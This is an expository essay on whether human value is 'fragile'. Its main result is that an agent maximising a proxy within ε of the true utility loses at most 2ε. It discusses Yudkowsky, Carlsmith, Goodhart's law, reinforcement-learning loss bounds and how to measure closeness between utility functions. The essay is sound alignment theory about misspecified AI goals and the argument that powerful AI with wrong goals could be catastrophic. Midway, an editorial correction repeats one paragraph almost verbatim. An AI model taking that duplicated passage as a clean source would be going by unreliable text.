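# Uniform approximation bounds on utility functions and the fragility of value

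## What does it mean to say that human value is fragile?

Value fragility is the claim that strong optimisation of slightly wrong values tends to produce outcomes of little true value. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named the idea in 2009. It has since become a premise in many arguments that a very powerful AI system will reshape the world badly if engineers cannot give it exactly the right goals, because nearly right goals are not good enough. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, still describe fragility as an assumption behind a core argument that AI is dangerous.

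The claim is partly philosophical, since it depends on what makes a future worth having. The rest is closer to mathematics and needs only a few terms. It concerns what happens when an agent maximises one function and we care about another.

### Options, proxies and loss

Suppose a visitor to a town with a hundred restaurants wants one good dinner. Each restaurant is an option, and its true utility, written u, is how good dinner there would really be for her on a scale from 0 to 10. She cannot know u before she eats, so she relies on an app's ratings, which also run from 0 to 10. The rating is a proxy, written u′, and she maximises it by going to the restaurant with the highest rating. Her loss is the true utility of the best available option minus the true utility of the option she chose. If the best dinner in town would have been worth 9 to her and the top-rated restaurant serves one worth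 8.6, her loss is 0.4. Machine-learning researchers call this loss regret.

Proxies like this are common. The philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that we care about education but measure test scores, and care about health but count steps. A proxy can leave out something that matters, give the right things the wrong weights, or track something that is only correlated with what we want. Neth also distinguishes two measures of loss. His "ideal proxy loss" is the loss just defined, while his "actual proxy loss" compares the outcome with the status quo. A visitor who would otherwise have had a hotel sandwich worth 5 loses 0.4 against the best dinner in town by trusting the app, but gains 3.6 over the sandwich. Defenders of fragility have in mind losses so large that the outcome is terrible by either measure.

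### Small everywhere, or small on average

Suppose the town has two apps. In the first, every rating is off by 0.2, some too high and some too low. The uniform error, written ε, is the largest gap between a rating and the truth, which here is 0.2. The average error over the hundred restaurants is also 0.2.

The second app is exactly right about ninety-nine restaurants. Dinner at the hundredth would give the visitor food poisoning and is worth 0, but a software fault has given it a rating of 10. The app's average error is 10 divided by 100, or 0.1, which is half that of the first app, but its uniform error is 10, the largest the scale allows. A visitor who picks the top-rated restaurant loses at most 0.4 with the first app, but loses 9 with the second because she picks the hundredth restaurant.

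On a graph with the options along the horizontal axis, true utility might be a low, smooth hill, and the proxy might follow the same curve except in one place, where it shoots up in a thin spike. The spike is so narrow that it barely affects the average gap between the curves, and testing the proxy on a few random options will probably miss it. But an agent that maximises the proxy will choose the option at the tip of the spike, however narrow the spike is, if it can find that option and act on it.

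The direction of the error also matters. A downward spike over a mediocre option does no harm, since the agent would not have chosen that option anyway. If the spike is over the best option, the agent chooses the second best and loses only the difference in value between them. Overrating an option is more dangerous because it can lead the agent to choose any option, however bad.

Cross and colleagues give an example in which an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. Letting both trains run straight on is worth 0.9 to the humans. Turning one of them is worth 0.7, turning the other 0.4, and turning both causes a crash, worth 0. The agent's values match the human ones for the first three settings but put the crash at 1.0, so it picks the crash despite being right about three settings in four. Adding switches can raise the level of agreement without making the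 agent any safer. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, and an agent that overvalues a single disastrous one in the same way would still choose it, despite being right about more than 99.9 per cent of them.

The harm done by optimising this very bad proxy also depends on how hard the agent optimises. Cross and colleagues treat optimising power as a number, k. One of their models of an optimiser multiplies the starting probability of each option by e raised to the power k·u′, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If all four railway settings start out equally likely, the expected human value is 0.5 when k is 0. The formula gives about 0.49 at k = 1, so weak optimisation does almost no harm, but the expected value falls to about 0.26 at k = 10 and to less than 0.01 at k = 50, where nearly all of it is lost.

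### Yudkowsky's claim

Yudkowsky opens his January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* by claiming that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that reliably inherits, in detail, human morals and "metamorals" (roughly, the standards by which people revise their morals).

Yudkowsky expects readers to find this provincial, since a galaxy of agents quite unlike us might find great value in goals of their own. He has no objection to strange beings with pleasures he could not begin to understand, and says that the future looks like this if things go right. But he argues that such a future will not come about unless some agent wants it, and he thinks that agents with most possible goal systems would not. He expects them to produce something dull, and his stock example is a universe tiled with paperclips.

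He supports the claim in the essay mostly with thought experiments, each of which removes one thing from a nearly complete specification of human values. A mind without boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over, finds a single highly optimised experience and replays it until the end of time. A mind that has all the feelings people enjoy, but does not care whether they are about something real, feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A mind that cares about everything except subjective experience makes genuine discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he admits he does not know whether this case is possible.

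Yudkowsky argues that even a very intelligent mind would see repetition as a mistake only if it already disliked repetition. He regards the human appetite for novelty as a particular product of evolution. An efficient maximiser would explore only as much as it needed to, then spend most of its time on the best alternative it had found. The argument relies heavily on this step, because without it one could hope that greater intelligence would repair small flaws in the goals.

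The claim is also more limited than its most quoted line, "A single blow and all value shatters", might suggest. Yudkowsky immediately adds that more than one possible blow would do this, but not every one, so many small errors could still be harmless. He has not always limited the claim this carefully. In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes him as saying elsewhere that if you start from an exact specification of worthwhile happiness and begin to mutate it, the value of what the AI creates falls off rapidly. That sounds like a claim about errors in most directions, which the thought experiments support much less well.

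In 2013 Yudkowsky argued in MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* that a goal system that is 90 per cent right does not deliver 90 per cent of the value, just as dialling nine of the ten digits of his phone number correctly does not connect you to somebody 90 per cent similar to him. The analogy assumes what it is meant to illustrate. Phone numbers that differ by one digit belong to unrelated people because of how telephone companies assign them, but whether similar value systems lead to unrelated futures is the question in dispute.

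The claim that human value is fragile is still disputed. When Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, the economist Robin Hanson replied with *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* In Hanson's paraphrase, one of their core arguments is that even if we know how evolution or training shaped a mind, we can predict little about what it will want outside that setting.

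### Carlsmith's definition

Carlsmith describes in words how wrong the values are and how hard the agent pursues them, neither of which Yudkowsky's opening statement specifies. He suggests that the lesson people tend to take from Yudkowsky is that extreme optimisation for a slightly wrong utility function tends to lead to valueless or horrible places. He also gives the claim a general form that does not mention human beings. If the values of two agents, A and B, differ slightly on reflection, then by default we should expect a future optimised very intensely for A's values to be quite low in value according to B's.

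"By default" makes this a claim about what usually happens, so a single counterexample does not refute it. Carlsmith himself offers some, such as an agent that wants at least one paperclip to exist and would be satisfied with a universe that another agent has filled with them. The claim is also limited to agents that optimise "very intensely", and Carlsmith doubts whether sophisticated agents would optimise that hard.

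"Values on reflection" are the values an agent would endorse after thinking them through under good conditions. Because the fragility claim uses this phrase, it can be confused with what Carlsmith calls extremely non-convergent reflection, the claim that two agents whose initial desires and ethical convictions differ slightly will still have at least somewhat different values once they finish reflecting. Fragility is about what happens afterwards, when somebody optimises hard for the values that reflection produced.

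Either claim could be true without the other. Perhaps a wide range of people would reason their way to the same values, while any agent with slightly different values would still build a worthless world. Or perhaps people would disagree forever and yet find each other's ideal futures rather good. If value is fragile and people's values also diverge, the uncomfortable consequence is that even a well-meaning neighbour's perfect world should look poor to you. Carlsmith notes that some of his friends would accept a future of repeated bliss or of experience machines, which Yudkowsky uses as examples of value destroyed. He calls the hope that humans in general would converge a strong and so far undefended empirical hypothesis, although his best guess is that small variations on a single person would often end up with the same values. These disagreements don't affect the mathematical question, which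 takes the true utility function as given, whoever's it is.

Beyond the thought experiments, the closest thing to a formal argument for fragility that Carlsmith has found comes from work on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the variant called Extremal Goodhart, a proxy that tracks value in ordinary cases stops tracking it in the extreme cases that optimisation selects. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, attribute this either to a proxy too simple to hold outside the observed range, or to a relationship between proxy and goal that changes beyond that range.

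In Carlsmith's sketch of the argument, the true utility and a slightly wrong proxy for it are correlated within a limited range of options. Extreme optimisation searches a far larger range, and somewhere in it the correlation breaks down. The highest possible proxy score then gives no information about an option's true utility, so you should expect about as much true utility as an option picked at random would have. Yudkowsky thinks a random arrangement of matter and energy is worth almost nothing, so on this argument extreme optimisation of the proxy would produce something nearly worthless, such as paperclips.

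Carlsmith does not think this argument is airtight, and says that anyone who relies on it needs to explain when and why the correlation breaks down. That seems the right step to question, since the rest of the argument follows from it fairly easily.

[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. The paragraph below replaces that whole paragraph, and the section then continues to its end.]

Carlsmith does not think this argument is conclusive, and says that anyone who relies on it needs to explain when and why the correlation breaks down. This is the right step to question, since the later steps follow fairly easily.

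Suppose an agent maximises a proxy that is never more than ε away from the true utility at any option, familiar or strange. A three-line proof shows that the agent loses at most 2ε compared with the best available option. On a scale from 0 for the worst available outcome to 1 for the best, an agent whose proxy is never off by more than 0.01 therefore gets at least 0.98, however hard it optimises and however large the space it searches. Most people would call such a proxy slightly wrong, so this result contradicts the claim that "slightly wrong values lead to worthless outcomes", taken literally.

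## Why does a proxy that is accurate everywhere cost so little?

Write x* for the option with the highest true utility and x′ for the option with the highest proxy score, which is the one the agent chooses. If the proxy is never more than ε away from the true utility, then:

- u(x′) ≥ u′(x′) − ε, because the proxy overrates x′ by at most ε.
- u′(x′) − ε ≥ u′(x*) − ε, because the agent chose x′, so x* cannot have a higher proxy score.
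- u′(x*) − ε ≥ u(x*) − 2ε, because the proxy underrates x* by at most ε.

Together these lines give u(x′) ≥ u(x*) − 2ε, so the agent may miss the best option, but the one it gets has utility within 2ε of the best.

Suppose an agent can bring about one of three futures, worth 100, 97 and 10, and its proxy is off by at most 2 for each. The best future then scores at least 98 on the proxy. The future worth 97 can score as much as 99, so the agent may choose it and lose 3, which is within the maximum possible loss of 4. The future worth 10 can score no more than 12, so the agent never chooses it. The agent could choose it only if the proxy were off by at least 45, at which point the best and worst futures could both score 55.

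The proof does not depend on how many futures there are, how strange they are or how cleverly the agent searches. One could add a billion bizarre futures, each worth less than 96, and the agent would choose none of them as long as the proxy stayed within 2 of the true utility.

Suppose an agent becomes more powerful and gains new options, and the proxy is within ε of the truth on those too. The best available option is now at least as good as before, so the agent's new choice is worth at most 2ε less than its old one, and it may be worth far more. In Carlsmith's sketch of Extremal Goodhart, widening the search destroys the value, but it can do almost no harm if the proxy is accurate everywhere. The agent also cannot leave us worse off than the status quo, Neth's other standard of comparison, if the best option beats the status quo by more than 2ε.

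### Could the bound be smaller?

An example with two options shows that the 2ε bound can't be made smaller. Suppose option A is worth 2ε, option B is worth 0, and the proxy gives both a score of ε. The proxy underrates A by ε and overrates B by ε, so its error never exceeds ε. Because the scores tie, the agent may pick B and lose 2ε.

Making A worth slightly less than 2ε and lowering its score by the same amount breaks the tie. B then wins outright, and the loss is only slightly less than 2ε. The restaurant visitor can also lose the full 2ε, but only when there is a tie. An app that is off by at most 0.2 can send her to a dinner worth 8.6 instead of one worth 9 only if it rates both 8.8.

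In the worst case, the proxy underrates the best option, x\*, and overrates the chosen option, x′, both by the full ε. This combination is only partly a matter of chance, because an agent that picks the highest score favours options that the proxy happens to overrate. The error at x′ therefore tends to be positive even when the errors are random, while the error at x\* has no such tendency.

### Only two errors enter the loss

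The proof uses the size of the error at just two options, and a little algebra gives a sharper result. Write e for the error, so that e(x) = u′(x) − u(x) is positive where the proxy overrates an option and negative where it underrates one. Substituting u = u′ − e into the loss gives

u(x*) − u(x′) = e(x′) − e(x*) − [u′(x′) − u′(x*)].

The bracket is the margin by which x′ outscores x* on the proxy. It cannot be negative, since x′ has the highest proxy score, so the loss is at most e(x′) − e(x*). Suppose x* is worth 100 and has a proxy score of 98, while x′ is worth 97 and has a proxy score of 99. The errors are −2 for x* and +2 for x′, a difference of 4, and subtracting the margin of 1 gives a loss of 3.

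A constant error therefore does no harm. A proxy that overrates every option by a million has a uniform error of a million, yet the agent still chooses the best option, because the errors at x′ and x* cancel. The loss is at most the spread between the largest and smallest errors. If every error lies between +3 and +5, the original bound allows a loss of 10, but the sharper one allows only 2. Similarly, a proxy that underrates options by up to ε but never overrates any leads to a loss of at most ε.

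*Relative Value Learning*, a paper on reinforcement learning (training agents through rewards), uses the fact that adding a constant to every value leaves an agent's preferences among actions unchanged. Its method learns only differences in value, and on Atari games it is competitive with a standard algorithm that learns the values themselves.

A small uniform error guarantees a small loss, but a proxy can also be very inaccurate without causing any loss, even when its errors are not constant. Squaring a set of positive utilities changes almost every number but keeps their order, so the agent still picks the best option. *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* (2025), a conference paper from 2000 that recently reappeared online, makes this point about estimates of how valuable a situation is. Even if every estimate a learning system can represent has a large error,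 one of them may still lead to optimal behaviour, because only the relative ordering of the available next situations matters.

We can also use the two-error formula to locate a proxy's errors after a bad outcome. If an agent that maximises a proxy loses L, the proxy must be off by at least L/2 at either the option the agent chose or the best option, because otherwise the two errors could not differ by as much as L. In the railway example of Cross and colleagues, the proxy scored the best setting correctly, so the loss came entirely from its error in scoring the crash.

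The loss depends on only two options, but we know which two only after the agent has chosen. Errors at other options help determine that choice, since x′ is whichever option scores highest on the proxy. A designer who wants a guarantee beforehand therefore has to control the error at every option that could be chosen, which is why the simple bound uses the uniform error.

### Weak optimisers, gambles and long plans

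Real agents seldom find the exact maximum. If an agent chooses an option whose proxy score is within δ of the highest, the same algebra applies, except that the chosen option may score up to δ below x* on the proxy, so the loss is at most 2ε + δ. This bound also covers cases with infinitely many options and no best one, where an agent can only approach the upper limit of the scores.

Harder optimisation improves the guarantee because it lowers δ without changing ε. If n options start out equally likely, the optimiser of Cross and colleagues, with optimising power k, falls short on the proxy by at most ln n divided by k on average. With four railway settings and k = 50, that is about 0.03. If the proxy were within 0.05 of the human values at every setting, the expected human value would be at least 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.03, or about 0.77, whereas the proxy that overrated the crash left almost no human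 value at the same k. The bound on the shortfall grows slowly with the number of options, and would be only about 0.14 with 1,024 settings.

Agents must also choose between gambles, because they cannot be sure what their actions will lead to. The expected utility of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If the proxy is within ε of the true utility for every outcome, the error in the average is also at most ε. The same bound therefore holds for gambles, provided that the agent and the people judging it agree about the probabilities.

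The 2ε bound can fail when the agent's probabilities are wrong. Suppose a medical agent has exactly the right values: a cure is worth 1, death is worth 0, and leaving the patient untreated is worth 0.5. The agent believes that a drug cures 99 per cent of patients, but it cures 1 per cent and kills the rest. The agent gives the drug and loses 0.49 in expected utility compared with leaving the patient untreated, although ε is zero. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and the agent's probability for any event is off by at most τ, the bound becomes 2ε + 2τ. Mastin and Jaillet treat wrong probabilities as a separate source of loss in sequential decisions. The 2ε bound therefore doesn't show that an agent with nearly right values is safe, because it doesn't rule out disasters caused by wrong beliefs.

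The remaining extension is to an agent that acts over many steps and receives a reward at each. A reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as a reward now, where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent might face. We can treat each policy as a single option and its total discounted reward as that option's utility.

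If the proxy reward is within ε of the true reward at each step, the two totals for any policy differ by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). An agent that maximises the proxy total therefore loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this bound is 100 times the one-step bound, but if rewards run from 0 to 1, the most that any policy can earn also grows from 1 to 100. An error of 0.01 per step then leads to a loss of at most 2 out of a possible 100, the same proportion as in a single decision.

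### The classical bound in reinforcement learning

The best-known result of this kind concerns a different error, the error in an estimated value function. Many reinforcement learning systems estimate the value function V*, which gives the total discounted reward an agent could earn from each state by acting optimally. An agent can use this estimate to act greedily, choosing at each step the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted estimated value of the next state.

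In small problems researchers can store a value for every state in a table, but in large ones they have to approximate. In the early 1990s it was unclear whether small approximation errors could lead to arbitrarily bad behaviour. Singh and Yee (1994) showed in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* that they could not. If the estimate is within ε of V* at every state, the greedy policy loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ) from any starting state. They credited the basic result to a 1987 textbook by Dimitri Bertsekas, whose bound was looser by a factor of γ.

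Their proof begins with the state where the greedy policy loses the most, an amount L. The action the agent takes there looks to it at least as good as the best one. The agent judges actions using estimates that are off by at most ε, and it discounts those estimates by γ. By the earlier argument about two options, the chosen action would therefore be worse than the best by at most 2γε if the agent acted optimally afterwards. But the agent keeps acting greedily, so it can lose up to L again from the next state, which is discounted to γL. Hence L ≤ 2γε + γL, and rearranging gives the bound L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ).

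Singh and Yee showed that if the rewards are also off by up to α, the bound becomes (2γε + 2α)/(1 − γ). With perfect value estimates this reduces to 2α/(1 − γ), which matches the result for whole policies. For systems that estimate a value for each action in each state, as Q-learning does, the bound is 2ε/(1 − γ). *Upper bounds on policy loss*, an online chapter based partly on their paper, also covers an agent that falls short of the greedy choice by up to δ at each step, which adds at most δ/(1 − γ) to the loss.

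The proof relies on two properties of expected reward that some other rules for valuing a gamble share. Improving every outcome never makes the gamble worse, and adding a fixed amount to every outcome adds that amount to the gamble's value. An error of at most ε in each outcome therefore shifts the gamble's value by at most ε. Heger (1996), in *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks*, generalised the analysis to agents that judge a policy by its worst case. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) gave the same bound of 2γε/(1 − γ) for a kind of risk-sensitive agent, and *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) extended it to a wider family of rules with these two properties.

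These bounds are much weaker in practice than the one for reward errors, though they look similar. The value of a state is already a total over many steps, and the bound multiplies the error in it by 2γ/(1 − γ), which is 198 when γ = 0.99. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, notes that a 1 per cent error in value then allows an error of up to 198 per cent in the policy, and calls this pessimistic but finite. But if rewards are never negative, an agent cannot lose more than 100 per cent of what was available, so a bound of 198 per cent rules out nothing.

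An example shows that this is not just an artefact of a cautious proof. A machine earns 1 per step for ever once the agent starts it, and nothing before that. With γ = 0.99, starting it now is worth 100 and waiting one step is worth 99. If the agent's estimates are off by 0.51, starting now can seem to be worth 99.49 and waiting 99.51, so the agent waits. It faces the same choice with the same estimates at every later step, so it never starts the machine and loses all 100, although its estimates were never off by much more than half a per cent.

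The 2ε bound still holds here. Waiting forever is worth 0 as a complete plan, and an agent that compared complete plans would choose it only if its proxy were off by at least 50 somewhere. The estimate of 99.51 was nearly right for a different plan, waiting once and then starting. The agent made a small mistake about the next step each time, and the mistakes added up. So whether the 2ε guarantee holds for a long-running agent depends on which quantity is accurate to within ε. Accurate rewards are enough if the agent plans well with them, but accurate estimates of each situation's value may not be.

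Singh and Yee themselves warned that an agent with a small loss may still be far from succeeding. Suppose an agent's only task is to reach a goal worth 1, which takes 20 steps, and γ is 0.5. Reaching the goal is then worth about a millionth at the start, so an agent that never gets there loses only about a millionth. Singh and Yee advised choosing rewards and discount factors carefully. For the same reason, ε means little without a fixed scale for the utilities.

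They also acknowledged that nobody can calculate ε directly without knowing V*. In reinforcement learning, V* satisfies an equation that links the value of each state to the rewards and the values of the states that follow. The amount by which an estimate violates this equation, divided by 1 − γ, gives an upper limit on ε. Nobody has a comparable equation for human values, so a proxy for them could be perfectly consistent and still wrong.

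### Wentworth's use of the bound

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, brought the 2ε argument into the debate about Goodhart's law. In 2022 he wrote an essay about "True Names", mathematical definitions that still capture what we mean when somebody optimises hard for them. One of his examples was electronic equipment that might leak secrets by radio. An engineer could try to make the radio signal uncorrelated with the signals inside the device, but an adversary might still find a subtler relationship. If the two have zero mutual information, meaning that knowing one doesn't help you predict the other, no adversary can learn anything from the radio signal.

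A commenter objected that no real device achieves exactly zero, and that nobody could confirm it if one did. Wentworth replied with the 2ε bound, which shows that a definition does not have to be exact to survive strong optimisation. He concluded that Goodhart problems are about generalisation, not approximation. In the real cases he had in mind, a proxy works well within some region but is not even roughly right well outside it.

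The commenter objected that a finite sample doesn't establish that mutual information is within ε of zero either, and that some quantities are impossible to compute even approximately. Wentworth compared this with software, where engineers write programs that avoid infinite loops even though no program can decide for every other program whether it will ever stop. They were arguing about whether anyone can meet the bound's condition, and neither disputed what follows if someone does.

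Wentworth made the same argument in 2024 in reply to Carlsmith's *An Even Deeper Atheism*, saying that its discussion of fragility had missed the point. When asked what difference this made, he said that one part of the essay would mostly stand, with slightly altered arguments, but that another would change a lot. Agents A and B may have very different ideas of what would satisfy A's values in extreme and unfamiliar circumstances. In the hardest version of the problem, there may be no privileged answer even to what A's values would mean there according to A.

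Only one of the two claims in his conclusion follows from the proof. A large loss does require a large error, of at least half the loss, at either the chosen option or the best one. But the option with the error need not be unfamiliar, since a software fault can give a wildly wrong rating to the most familiar restaurant in town. That large errors usually occur on unfamiliar options is an empirical claim about how people build proxies and how machines learn them. It is plausible, but it needs separate evidence.

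### Which claim does the proof refute?

Let G be the difference in true utility between the best available option and one that we would call worthless. Suppose an agent's utility function is within ε of the true one at every available option, and the agent chooses the option it scores highest. If 2ε is less than G, the proof shows that the chosen option cannot be worthless, however powerful the agent is and whatever the options are.

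Carlsmith's general form of the fragility claim is also false on this reading. If A's values are within ε of B's for every possible future, then A's favorite future is at most 2ε worse than the best one by B's standards. The same holds with A and B exchanged, so each could let the other control the universe and lose at most 2ε by its own standards. Anyone defending the claim has to mean something else by values that "differ slightly".

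Yudkowsky's examples use a different sense of "slightly wrong". The mind without boredom is only slightly wrong in the sense that it lacks one part of human values. But it gives close to the highest possible score to a future of endless repetition, which Yudkowsky considers almost worthless. On a scale from 0 to 1, the error there is close to 1, so the uniform error is almost as large as it can be, and the proof does not refute the example.

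## What counts as a small difference between two utility functions?

Whether an ε of 0.01 is small depends on the scale of the utility function. If the restaurant visitor and her app both start scoring dinners out of 100 instead of 10, she still ranks them the same way, but an app that was off by at most 0.2 is now off by at most 2, and her largest possible loss grows from 0.4 to 4. The 2ε bound holds on both scales, but we can't judge the app from ε without knowing the scale.

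How freely we can choose the numbers in a utility function depends on which preferences they have to represent. If an agent only ever picks among sure things, any numbers in the right order will do. If it also picks among gambles, it compares their average utilities, which leaves us less freedom. We can still multiply all the utilities by the same positive number or add the same number to each, but most other changes would alter some preference.

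Decision theorists face this problem when they measure how far people's choices depart from a theory. In *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, Chambers and Echenique (2026) prove that if someone almost obeys an axiom of rational choice, a utility function that fits her choices is close to one that obeys the axiom exactly. They warn that such results "only become meaningful" with a normalisation, a rule for picking one utility function from all the equivalent ones. Without that rule, switching to equivalent functions could make the distance as small or as large as we like. In their theorem on risky choices, both functions assign 0 to the worst prize and 1 to the best.

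On that scale, an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between an option worth 0.7 and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best prize and a 30 per cent chance of the worst. An error of ε = 0.01 is then a mistake of one percentage point in the chance of the best prize.

The agent's choices don't depend on the scale of its proxy either. If an app rates restaurants out of 100 and its ratings are always ten times the visitor's own scores out of 10, it ranks the restaurants perfectly. Yet it gives 90 to a dinner the visitor scores at 9, an error of 81 that disappears when its ratings are divided by 10. Multiplying a proxy by a positive number or adding a constant never changes which option scores highest, so we can adjust the proxy in these ways to fit u as closely as possible before measuring ε, and the 2ε bound still holds.

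Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, show that the raw distance between two reward functions can be a very poor measure of how differently they rank policies. If you multiply a reward function by a tiny positive number, the result is very close to its own negative, although the two rank all policies in opposite orders. Multiplying by a huge positive number instead moves the function far from the original without changing the ranking.

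Their own distance is designed to ignore such differences. It removes changes to the rewards that never affect the ranking of policies, divides each reward function by its size, and then measures the gap. In finite environments, they prove that a small distance is necessary and sufficient for a low worst-case loss, measured as a share of the true reward's range. Any other distance with both properties agrees with theirs up to constant factors. This nearly settles what "small" should mean, but only for a strict notion of loss. That loss covers every switch from one policy to another that scores at least as well on the proxy, so a proxy can be far from the true reward by this distance even when the policy that maximizes the proxy is also the best one under the true reward.

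The distance is also hard to estimate from samples. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated it at about 0.90 for a reward function that encodes exactly the same preferences as the true one, though the correct value was 0. Their estimate for the true reward's negative was 1.71, so the estimates ranked the two functions correctly despite being inaccurate.

### When does the bound guarantee nothing?

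The range of u, R, is the difference in utility between the best and worst available options. An agent can lose at most R, so the 2ε bound is uninformative once ε reaches half of R.

Any proxy can be rescaled so that its largest error is barely more than R/2, half the range of u. This is true even of a proxy that ranks the options backwards. Shrinking its scores until they are nearly equal and shifting them to the midpoint of u's range brings the error that low without changing what the agent chooses. A proxy therefore has a guarantee only if some rescaling brings its largest error below R/2.

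The ratio 2ε/R is the largest share of the range that the agent can lose. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), a paper on learning decision rules from people's choices, reports losses in this form, dividing the average loss by the average range because some decisions have much lower stakes than others.

The measured size of a difference depends on which options set the ends of the scale. Cross and colleagues use two conventions. In their model of a finite world, 0 is the worst imaginable outcome and 1 is the best, and no available state has to reach either. In their continuous model, the scale runs from the worst state of the modelled world to the best. An error that is tiny on the scale of everything imaginable can be as large as the whole difference between the options in a small decision. If an agent must choose between two wordings of a letter, worth 0.500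 and 0.505 on that scale, a proxy with an ε of 0.01 does not guarantee that it picks the better one. For a fixed ε, the guarantee is more useful for an agent that can do a great deal of good or harm.

Terrible outcomes widen the range in a more worrying way. Suppose the best future is worth 100, an empty universe 0, and a universe full of suffering −9,900. The range is 10,000, so a proxy that is off by at most 1 per cent of the range can be off by 100. The agent can then lose up to 200, so it could choose the empty universe. On a scale from 0 to 1 the empty universe scores 0.99, so a guarantee of 0.98 is reassuring only if nothing we would call worthless scores that high. To rule out worthless futures, 2ε has to be smaller than the gap between the best future and a worthless one, and that gap may be only a small part of R.

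### Errors measured as a percentage

Percentages remove the dependence on the unit. Let every available option be worth at least 0, and let the proxy be off by at most a fraction δ of each option's true utility, where δ is less than 1. Then:

- (1 + δ)u(x′) ≥ u′(x′), because the proxy overrates x′ by at most that fraction.
- u′(x′) ≥ u′(x\*), because the agent chose x′.
- u′(x\*) ≥ (1 − δ)u(x\*), because the proxy underrates x\* by at most that fraction.

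Together these give u(x′) ≥ u(x\*) × (1 − δ)/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.1, the agent gets at least 0.9/1.1, or about 82 per cent, of the best value. It can do as badly as this if one option is worth 110 and another 90, because a proxy with errors of 10 per cent can score both at 99, and the agent may then pick the worse one. With δ = 0.5 the guarantee falls to a third, and it stays above zero for any δ below 1.

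This guarantee allows large errors on good options but almost none on bad ones. An option worth 0 must score exactly 0. If δ = 0.1 and the best future is worth 1,000, a future worth 1 can score at most 1.1. The condition therefore rules out a high score for a worthless option, so a designer who claims to meet it is making a strong claim.

Chambers and Echenique use a similar measure for discount factors, which shrink towards zero as the delay grows. For distant dates, one discount factor can be ten times another even though they differ very little in absolute terms, so their theorem limits the logarithm of the ratio. If the logarithm of u′/u never exceeds 0.1 in absolute value, the argument above guarantees at least e^(−0.2) of the best value, again about 82 per cent.

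The size of a percentage error still depends on where zero is. Adding 1,000 to every utility changes no preference, but it raises a 10 per cent error on a utility of 110 from 11 to 111.

The guarantee can also fail when values are negative. If even the best option is worth −100, the formula gives a minimum of −82, which no option provides. If the agent chooses among sure outcomes and at least one of them is positive, the guarantee still holds, because an error below 100 per cent can't turn a negative score into a positive one. It no longer holds when the agent has to add good and bad together. Suppose a safe option is worth 8 and a gamble offers an even chance of 1,000 or −1,100, which is worth −50 on average. A proxy that is off by 10 per cent can score the gamble's outcomes at 1,100 and −990, for an average of 55, so the agent takes the gamble. The same problem arises without any chance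 involved if a future contains 1,000 units of happiness and 1,100 of suffering, and the proxy misjudges each by 10 per cent before adding them.

Moving the zero point down to the worst outcome makes all the utilities non-negative, but the guarantee is still weak. In the example with the universe full of suffering, the best future would then have a utility of 10,000 and the empty universe 9,900. A guarantee of 82 per cent of the best future's utility is about 8,200, well below that of the empty universe.

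### Small changes to a description

So far, "close" has meant that two functions assign similar numbers to each option. People also call two sets of values close when their descriptions look alike, but two functions are often close in only one of these senses. The research agenda *Formalizing the fragility of values* gives the example of putting a minus sign in front of the whole specification. This is "essentially a one-bit change", yet an agent that maximises the result seeks out the worst outcome available. If true utilities range from −1 to 1, the flipped function is off by 2 at each end, which is the width of the entire range. Conversely, two programmers could write utility functions that share almost no code but assign the same number to every option.

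The same agenda points out that small changes usually have small effects. If the values are represented by a convex loss function (roughly, one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point), a slight change in its parameters moves the optimum only slightly.

An error in a weight is an intermediate case. Suppose true utility is benefit minus harm, and an agent's proxy gives benefit a weight of 1.01 instead of 1. The agent can choose either a small project with a benefit of 1 and no harm, or a scheme that does 1,005 units of harm for every 1,000 units of benefit. If the scheme can produce at most 100 units of benefit, its proxy score is at most 0.5 and the small project's is 1.01, so the agent correctly chooses the small project. If the scheme can grow to a million units of benefit, its proxy score is 5,000 and its true utility is −5,000, and the agent chooses it. The weight is off by 1 per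 cent in both cases, but the uniform error grows from about 1 to about 10,000.

This matters for the claim that more power does no harm if the proxy stays within a fixed ε of the true utility function. A fixed error in a weight doesn't meet that condition, because the maximum error in utility grows with the largest amount of the weighted feature that the agent can produce.

If the features are bounded, small errors in the weights cause only a small loss. When no feature can exceed 1 in size and the absolute errors in the weights add up to ε, the proxy is off by at most ε for every option, and the loss is at most 2ε. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* proves a bound of this form for its learned rules. Distances between weights need a normalisation too. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) switches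 between scaling the weights to add up to 1 and scaling them to form a vector of length 1. A guarantee of ε under one convention becomes ε√d under the other, where d is the number of features, so it is five times looser with 25 features.

Cross and colleagues ask what can go wrong when an agent cares about everything people care about, and always wants more of each thing, but trades them off at different rates. In one of their examples, human value is 2a + b and the agent's is a + 2b. If a and b can both reach 1 at once, people and the agent want the same outcome, so nothing is lost. But if a and b cannot add up to more than 1, people would choose a = 1, which is worth 2 to them, while the agent chooses b = 1, which is worth 1 to them. Half the value is lost in the second case and none in the first, although the two utility functions are the same in both.

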